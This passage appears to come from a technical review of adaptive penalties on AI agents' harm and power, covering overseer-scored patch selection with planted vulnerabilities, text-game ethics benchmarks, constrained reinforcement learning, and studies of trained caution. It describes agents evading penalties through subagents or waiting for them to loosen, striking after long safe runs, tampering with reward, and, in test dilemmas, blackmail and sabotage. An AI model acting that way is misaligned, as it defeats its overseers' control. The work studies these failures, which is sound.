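The bound follows from a limit on how far λ can rise. The net rise in λ equals η times the number of harms beyond what the target allows. λ can never exceed λ̄ by more than η, because above λ̄ the agent takes only the baseline action, which does no harm, and λ falls again. The number of excess harms is therefore at most (λ̄ − λ₀ + η) ÷ η.

Suppose λ̄ is 10, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1. The bound permits 10 ÷ 0.1 + 1 = 101 harms more than the target allows. With a 5% target, that is up to 151 harms in the first 1,000 steps, or 15.1%. Over 100,000 steps, the same 101 harms add about 0.1 percentage points to the harm rate.

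An agent can come very close to this limit. Overman and Bayati construct a case with one harmful action. With the numbers used here, that action scores 10 more than the baseline and has a penalty of 1. The agent takes it at every step until λ reaches 10, which happens after 106 harms in a row. The target would have allowed about five harms over those steps. After that, λ falls below 10 about once every 20 steps, and the agent does harm again each time.

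The theorem requires a finite λ̄, which in turn requires some penalty on every action except the baseline. It also requires that the baseline never do harm, that the system observe the loss exactly and immediately, and that λ₀ be at most λ̄ + η. It assumes nothing about which situations arise, so it holds even if an adversary picks them. This is an advantage over a fixed coefficient, which a designer has to choose with particular situations in mind.

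The number of excess harms depends on λ̄, the largest ratio of extra task score to penalty among all available actions. If the bound B ÷ κ is smaller than λ̄, it can be used instead. A more capable agent may find a plan with 100 times the extra score for the same penalty.

| λ̄ | Excess harms permitted, η = 0.1 | Excess harms permitted, η = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101 | 2 |
| 100 | 1,001 | 11 |
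| 1,000 | 10,001 | 101 |

λ does catch up with the improved agent eventually, whereas a fixed coefficient would stay too small for good. But at η = 0.1 every extra point of λ takes about ten more harms.

The table also shows that the choice of unit still matters. Dividing all the overseers' scores by 10 multiplies λ̄ by 10 and so permits about ten times as many harms. To keep harms few, a designer has to match η to the scale of the scores, which requires much the same knowledge as choosing λ directly.

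A large η can make the agent too cautious after a harm. At η = 10, one harm raises λ by 9.5, and the agent may do little but the baseline for the next 19 steps. In Lekeufack and colleagues' crowd experiment, though, larger step sizes worked better. The robot collided with someone at a step size of 50, because its penalty for closeness grew too slowly, but crossed safely in 16 to 17 seconds at step sizes from 100 to 1,000. A robot with no such penalty took under nine seconds and hit someone, and one with a fixed, cautious setting never arrived.

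The designer could also start with a high λ. If λ₀ equals λ̄, the bound permits only one excess harm. The agent does nothing at first, and λ falls by 0.005 per step until a harm raises it again. This automates the search from the strict end, but the search now ends at a harm rather than at the first useful behavior.

### Coding tasks and text games

In Overman and Bayati's coding test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the agent and wrote three patches for each of 300 software issues. Ten copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. Each saw the patch and four random files from the project, and rated how clean or suspicious the patch looked. The task score U was higher for patches the agent had spent longer on, so the most thorough patch always scored highest. Only that patch could contain a planted vulnerability. The step size was 0.3.

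| Target | Patches with a vulnerability | Issues solved | Issues solved by a random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets, especially the strict ones, but with a 5% target it solved less than half as many issues as it did with no penalty.

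The last column is a new calculation, not Overman and Bayati's. It gives the expected result of ignoring the overseers and choosing at random between the most thorough patch and the minimal one, with the thorough patch chosen just often enough to produce the same share of vulnerabilities. With the overseers, the system solved between one and four more issues out of 300. Overseers who could always spot a vulnerability would have let it solve roughly 20% of the issues with no vulnerabilities. So the controller met its targets mostly by using the thorough patch less often, and only slightly by identifying which thorough patches had vulnerabilities. This is consistent with the theorem, which holds for poor overseers as well as good ones, though good overseers make the agent more useful at a given rate of harm.

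In a simpler version of the test, the agent had harmful instructions in 30% of cases. With a 5% target, the system blocked 79% of the attempts but fell back on the baseline for two-thirds of all issues. With a 20% target, it blocked only a third of the attempts and fell back on the baseline for 21% of issues.

The strongest result comes from a test in which Overman and Bayati raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% for the middle 100 issues, then lowered it again. The target rate was 5%, and the realized rates in the three periods were 6.7%, 6.1% and 3.8%. A rival method, in which the overseers voted and the system kept refitting the score needed for approval, let through 18.2% in the middle period.

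The second experiment used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the moves for their value in the game, and five Haiku overseers each scored them for one concern, such as honesty or fairness. Players can't choose to do nothing in these games, so the baseline was the move with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. Each figure averages ten runs of 100 steps, with λ starting at zero and η at 0.1.

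| Target | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

A 15% target did not reduce reward in the first game but reduced it by about a fifth in the second. Overman and Bayati attribute the slight overshoot of the 5% target in the first game to the short runs. This is plausible, since even a λ̄ of 1 would permit 11 excess harms in 100 steps. The violation counts include only those that another copy of Sonnet 4.5 detected, so any it missed count as safe moves.

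Neither experiment measures power, because the overseers judge how a patch or a move looks. A smaller grid-world test comes closer to Turner's formula. The agent crosses a grid where eight species multiply in summer and decline in winter, and each overseer is the attainable value of an auxiliary reward for one species. Adjusting λ instead of fixing it at 0.2 raised the total reward from 62 to 70, with harm on 22.9% of steps rather than 22.5%.

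On one 70-step walk in summer, the agent with the adjusted λ harmed 61 creatures, against 88 for the agent with the fixed λ. In winter it harmed 55, against 19 for the agent with the fixed λ. Overman and Bayati consider the winter result the right tradeoff, because the agent with the adjusted λ also explored nearly twice as many cells. But it means the target works as an allowance, because when the world becomes safer, λ falls and the agent takes more risks until harm returns to the permitted rate.

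### Learned multipliers

Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning have long adjusted λ in much the same way, though usually during training. The designer sets a limit on some average cost, such as collisions per run. The algorithm raises λ, which this field calls a Lagrange multiplier, when the measured cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation". It warns that if the multiplier changes too slowly, the agent breaks the limit, and if it changes too aggressively, the agent becomes overcautious.

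The standard update responds to the total of past violations, so λ can keep rising after the agent has begun to improve, and then overshoot. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reduced these swings by also responding to the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing. The swings arise because, for an agent whose behavior is held fixed, λ enters the objective only as a multiplier of (cost − limit). The exact best response is therefore the highest permitted λ whenever the cost is over the limit and zero whenever it is under. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove this cause.

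In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained 2,480 agents on eight simulated robot tasks and compared two update rules with a well-chosen fixed λ. None of the three was consistently best. On one navigation task with a cost limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit on average, and with a limit of 10, one of the update rules ended at a cost of 27. Spoor and colleagues conclude that such methods do not strictly enforce a limit. Some designers have returned to a fixed penalty weight. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses one to train language models. Its theoretical bound requires a larger weight as the tolerated violation shrinks, but its experiments use a moderate one.

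The method most similar to Overman and Bayati's, from *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026), also adjusts λ after training. It leaves the trained network unchanged and updates λ after each episode, according to whether the agent exceeded its cost budget. Compared with an earlier method without a multiplier, it had lower average cost in all five test environments and lower reward in four. In one environment, where a four-legged robot must stay below a hidden speed limit, the share of episodes over budget fell from 36% to 18%. But each violation was about twice as large, around 12 units over budget instead of 6, so the total excess did not change. Some of this difference appeared even with λ held at zero, and adjusting λ increased it. A method that makes harms less frequent can therefore also make each one larger, which matters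 a great deal if one of them could be a catastrophe.

### A harm that happens once

Until an agent causes its first harm, whether a catastrophe or something less serious, λ can only fall or stay level, so it can't rise towards the value that would prevent a catastrophe. The guarantee doesn't help either, because the 1 in its formula permits one excess harm even when λ starts at λ̄. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and say it should complement monitoring of individual actions.

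A stricter target doesn't solve this. With a target of one harm in a million steps, λ still falls, though much more slowly. With a target of zero, λ never falls, so a designer who started with a sufficient coefficient would be safe. But this is the same as using a fixed λ, and the designer has to know the sufficient value in advance.

A more promising idea is to count minor harms as losses, so that λ rises before anything terrible happens. Under the switching rule, this protects against a catastrophe only if the minor harms add at least as much task score per unit of penalty as the catastrophe does. Suppose a minor harm adds 0.1 to the baseline task score and has a penalty of 1. The controller will keep λ near 0.1, which is enough to deter the harm most of the time. A catastrophe that adds 1 and has a penalty of 40 needs a λ of only 0.025, so the controller would prevent that too. But if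 the catastrophe adds 50, deterring it takes a λ of 1.25, and the agent will choose it as soon as it becomes possible.

Limiting average harm also doesn't restrict when harms occur. After 10,000 safe steps, an agent could cause about 500 harms in a row and still meet a 5% target. During the safe steps, λ may have fallen to zero, however high it once was. An agent that behaved well until a large opportunity appeared would then face the weakest penalty when it mattered most.

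The adjustment also depends on detecting the harm. If inspectors find only half of all harms, the controller holds the recorded rate at 5% while the true rate is about 10%. Overman and Bayati show that if a loss can take up to D steps to be detected, the bound permits D more harms, which means 1,000 more for a coding agent whose security flaws surface 1,000 tasks later. Random errors in the reports are less serious because they average out over time.

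A harmless baseline is not always available. Lekeufack and colleagues note that whether a safe decision exists depends on the setting. In the coding test, four ways of choosing the baseline patch all gave rates between 9.8% and 11.1% for a 10% target, but two of the three patches were always clean, so the test did not cover cases with no clean patch.

The difficulty goes beyond this method. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) notes that most guarantees for learning by trial and error assume that every mistake can be repaired. An agent that can learn about an action only by trying it can't know whether an untried action leads to disaster. The paper lets the agent ask a mentor what to do, and proves that in general the agent must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple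 enough to learn, the total risk the agent adds to the mentor's own and the rate at which it asks questions can both fall towards zero.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with the option of not acting, which is closer to a penalty with a no-op. Their algorithm experiments only where it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic, which in practice means situations fairly similar to familiar ones. They prove that the agent has no safe way to discover which actions are worth taking when every situation is far from anything it has seen.

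## Whether a calibrated penalty produces a cautious trained agent

Nearly all the results so far concern an agent that computes U − λI for every possible plan and picks the plan with the highest total. Most current AI agents are neural networks, which don't contain this formula unless training happens to produce it. During training, the designer's program computes the reward and the penalty, and a learning algorithm uses them to adjust the network. After training, the program usually stops computing either number, and the network acts on what it has learned.

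In 2022 Turner argued that researchers, himself included, had misunderstood what reward does to a network trained with it. He later added a warning to his 2020 account of the own-reward penalty, saying that the account wrongly treats reward functions as specifying goals.

### Reward as reinforcement

Turner's argument is about policy-gradient methods, which make a network's actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed them. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the reward, which probably involve recognizing and carrying trash. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but its training hasn't strengthened any plan for getting the button pressed. Turner therefore expects it to keep putting trash away rather than seize the button.

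Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for earning a lot of reward. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, training favors going to red objects as much as it favors earning reward.

The same ambiguity affects a penalty. If designers penalize the workshop robot each time it fetches machines from the storeroom, it might learn to avoid gaining power, to avoid storerooms, or to avoid whatever it expects them to penalize. All three habits earn the same reward in the workshop. But a robot that had learned to avoid only storerooms would have no reason to turn down extra machines that someone offered to deliver.

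Some learning algorithms provably converge on the plan with the most reward, but Turner points out that these proofs don't describe realistic training. They typically require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which is harmless in a grid world but elsewhere would mean taking catastrophic actions.

Not everyone accepts Turner's view. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* asks for proofs or experiments, and reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern had argued that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Turner limited his argument mainly to systems that don't plan this way, and suggested that the important factor is probably how much of an agent's computation goes into searching while it acts.

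By 2025 Turner considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, because language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it. He still predicted that it wouldn't arise spontaneously. He cited an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude, step by step, to modify its own reward function, which it did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That is evidence about tampering, but weaker evidence about whether a model pursues reward in other ways. A power penalty faces a problem even if Turner is only partly right. If training can produce several habits that earn the same reward, a designer can't tell from the formula which one the network has learned.

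### Which results carry over

The switching rule, the bound B ÷ κ and the buffer theorem still hold for any system that actually chooses the option with the highest U − λI. They apply to the coding system that Overman and Bayati built, because a separate selection rule, not the network that wrote the patches, decides which patch to submit.

When applied to a network trained on penalized reward, the same results are guesses about what training will produce. One guess is that if λ is large enough to make every catastrophe unattractive to a planner, the trained network will avoid catastrophes. Another is that lowering λ moves the network through its plans in order of increasing penalty. Designers rely on this second guess when they start with a large λ and then lower it.

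A trained network can also stay cautious after the penalty has weakened. Li and Shi penalized language-model agents for breaking checkable rules, then gradually withdrew the penalty once the agents reliably followed the rules. Their full method still ended with almost no violations. A planner would have gone back to breaking the rules as soon as λ was too low for the penalty to outweigh the gain.

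Turner's objection also weakens some criticisms of power penalties. A planner searching for ways around the formula would find tricks such as building a subagent, using a device to hold auxiliary values constant, or waiting for the designers to loosen the penalty. A network that never tried these tricks in training was never reinforced for them. It might still think of them, especially if it has learned to look for ways to avoid penalties, but the formula alone doesn't imply that it will.

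Turner and colleagues' agents in the Game of Life worlds were trained networks, so their smaller side effects are direct evidence that a penalty can make a network more careful. But the agents had no chance to take power from people in those worlds, so the experiments don't show how they would have responded to such a chance.

### What λ does during training

In reinforcement learning, λ affects which of the network's attempts become more likely. A common method for language models samples a group of attempts at the same task. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average total from the attempt's total, and often divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the totals vary. Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

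Suppose a group contains one attempt that does nothing, one that follows a modest plan (task reward 5, penalty 1 unit) and one that follows a bold plan (task reward 8, penalty 4 units). The table gives each attempt's total, with its standardized score in brackets.

| | Do nothing | Modest plan | Bold plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 0 (−1.37) | 4.5 (0.39) | 6 (0.98) |
| λ = 2 | 0 (−0.71) | 3 (1.41) | 0 (−0.71) |
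| λ = 2, rewards and penalties both × 100 | 0 (−0.71) | 300 (1.41) | 0 (−0.71) |
| λ = 2, only task rewards × 100 | 0 (−1.32) | 498 (0.21) | 792 (1.11) |

Multiplying both the task rewards and the penalties by 100 makes no difference, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. Multiplying only the task rewards by 100, however, changes the bold plan from discouraged to most strongly encouraged. Standardizing therefore removes the overall scale of the totals but keeps the balance between reward and penalty that λ sets.

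λ can only affect behavior that appears in the group. Suppose the network never tries the bold plan, so the group contains just the other two attempts. With λ = 0 their totals are 0 and 5, and with λ = 4.9 they are 0 and 0.1. After standardizing, the scores are −1 and 1 in both cases, so the network receives exactly the same training. A designer who chose λ = 2 to rule out the bold plan would have done nothing to discourage it. This is likely to happen with catastrophes, since designers won't deliberately let an agent attempt a real one. They could simulate catastrophes, but would then depend on the network treating the real situation like the simulated one.

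Some training methods remove even the balance that λ sets. Li and Shi normalize the penalty and the task reward separately before combining them, so that neither overwhelms the other. If a designer standardizes the three plans' penalties (0, −λ and −4λ) separately from the task rewards, the scores are 0.98, 0.39 and −1.37 for any λ. The weights used to combine the two signals then determine the balance, and a λ calculated from the switching rule has no effect.

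### Experiments with language models

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language-model agent with a penalty on power itself and compared different penalty weights. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that work on side effects has mostly tested agents that were already trained. One such test, ToolEmu, replaces an agent's tools with a language model that imitates them, so risky actions have no real consequences.

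The training experiments closest to this question penalize particular kinds of bad behavior. Li and Shi tested their method on system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Agents trained only on task outcomes solved the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. With the penalty and its supporting measures, nearly all episodes were free of violations, and task success stayed high. The result held for models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters on new instances of the tasks, though these came from the same families as the training tasks. This is good evidence that a penalty can teach a rule that a program can check, but gaining power is harder to check.

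Larger penalties don't always work better. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found that increasing penalties during training slowed language models' discovery of loopholes in simulated regulations but didn't stop it.

*RLNVR* (2025) describes the opposite failure. Its developers trained a language model with several penalties, including ones for repetition, empty responses and echoing text. Together these outweighed the positive rewards, and the model began echoing its prompts. Echoing was penalized too, but a more creative response risked several penalties. The developers had to cut the penalties sharply. This resembles the inaction that a very large λ produces in a planner, except that the model learned a useless behavior instead of doing nothing.

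### How far trained caution carries

A penalty tuned on one set of situations helps prevent catastrophes only if the caution it teaches extends to new situations. The best evidence on whether it does comes from other kinds of safety training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, but this reduced its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%.

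When the examples also included the assistant's reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on cases close to the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

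A very different set of examples worked better, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice without facing any temptation itself. Training on 3 million tokens of these examples matched the result from 85 million tokens of cases similar to the test, and the model also did better in an audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, as misbehavior rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave).

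Small details of a situation can also affect how an agent behaves. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A designer who tested a penalized agent in only one kind of setting could easily miss an effect like this.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that in Anthropic's experience, alignment training often generalizes poorly, and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes it harder to tell from a model's written reasoning whether it turned down an opportunity because of the power involved or for an incidental reason.

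Two models given the same alignment training can adopt different values, depending on what they were trained on before. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed this by first training models on different documents about their intended values. If penalized training works similarly, two networks trained with the same λ on the same tasks could differ in how they treat a new opportunity to gain power.

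More encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents developed training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in multi-turn behavioral audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. So training aimed at a specific failure can carry over to new tests and larger models. But public benchmarks for these failures already existed, whereas a designer who fears an unforeseen route to power has no benchmark for it.

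None of these studies tested a power penalty. Most of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments trained the model to imitate good answers, whereas a penalty discourages bad attempts. However, they report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. Their results suggest that the range of training situations, and the reasons the network learns for acting well, may matter more than the exact value of λ.

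### Applying the penalty when the agent acts

A designer can have a separate selector apply the penalty to the network's proposals each time the agent acts, as in Overman and Bayati's system. This avoids relying on what the network has learned, and the theorems then apply to the choice among the proposals, whatever the network's goals are.

To apply a power penalty, the selector needs an estimate of each action's effect on power before the agent takes it. The EELMA algorithm from *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) is a possible starting point. It uses text records of what an agent observed and did to estimate empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much the agent can influence its surroundings. A penalty would also need a forecast for actions that aren't yet in any record. Empowerment also differs from attainable value, so the designer would have to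 choose a new unit and a new λ.

The network must also be unable to act except through the selector. If it can run a program while preparing its proposals, it can gain power before the selector has compared them. Designers can limit this with guards outside the model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes two such guards. Progent gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR blocks calls with effects that are hard to reverse. These are hard limits, so they don't require a λ, but someone has to decide in advance what to forbid.

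Training can undermine the selector as well. If designers reward the network for proposals that the selector accepts, they also reinforce harmful proposals whose power the selector underestimates. Training then pushes κ, the smallest penalty on any harmful action, towards zero, which raises the bound B ÷ κ. Designers can avoid this by keeping the selector's decisions out of training, but then the network learns no caution from the penalty, and the selector has to catch every dangerous proposal.
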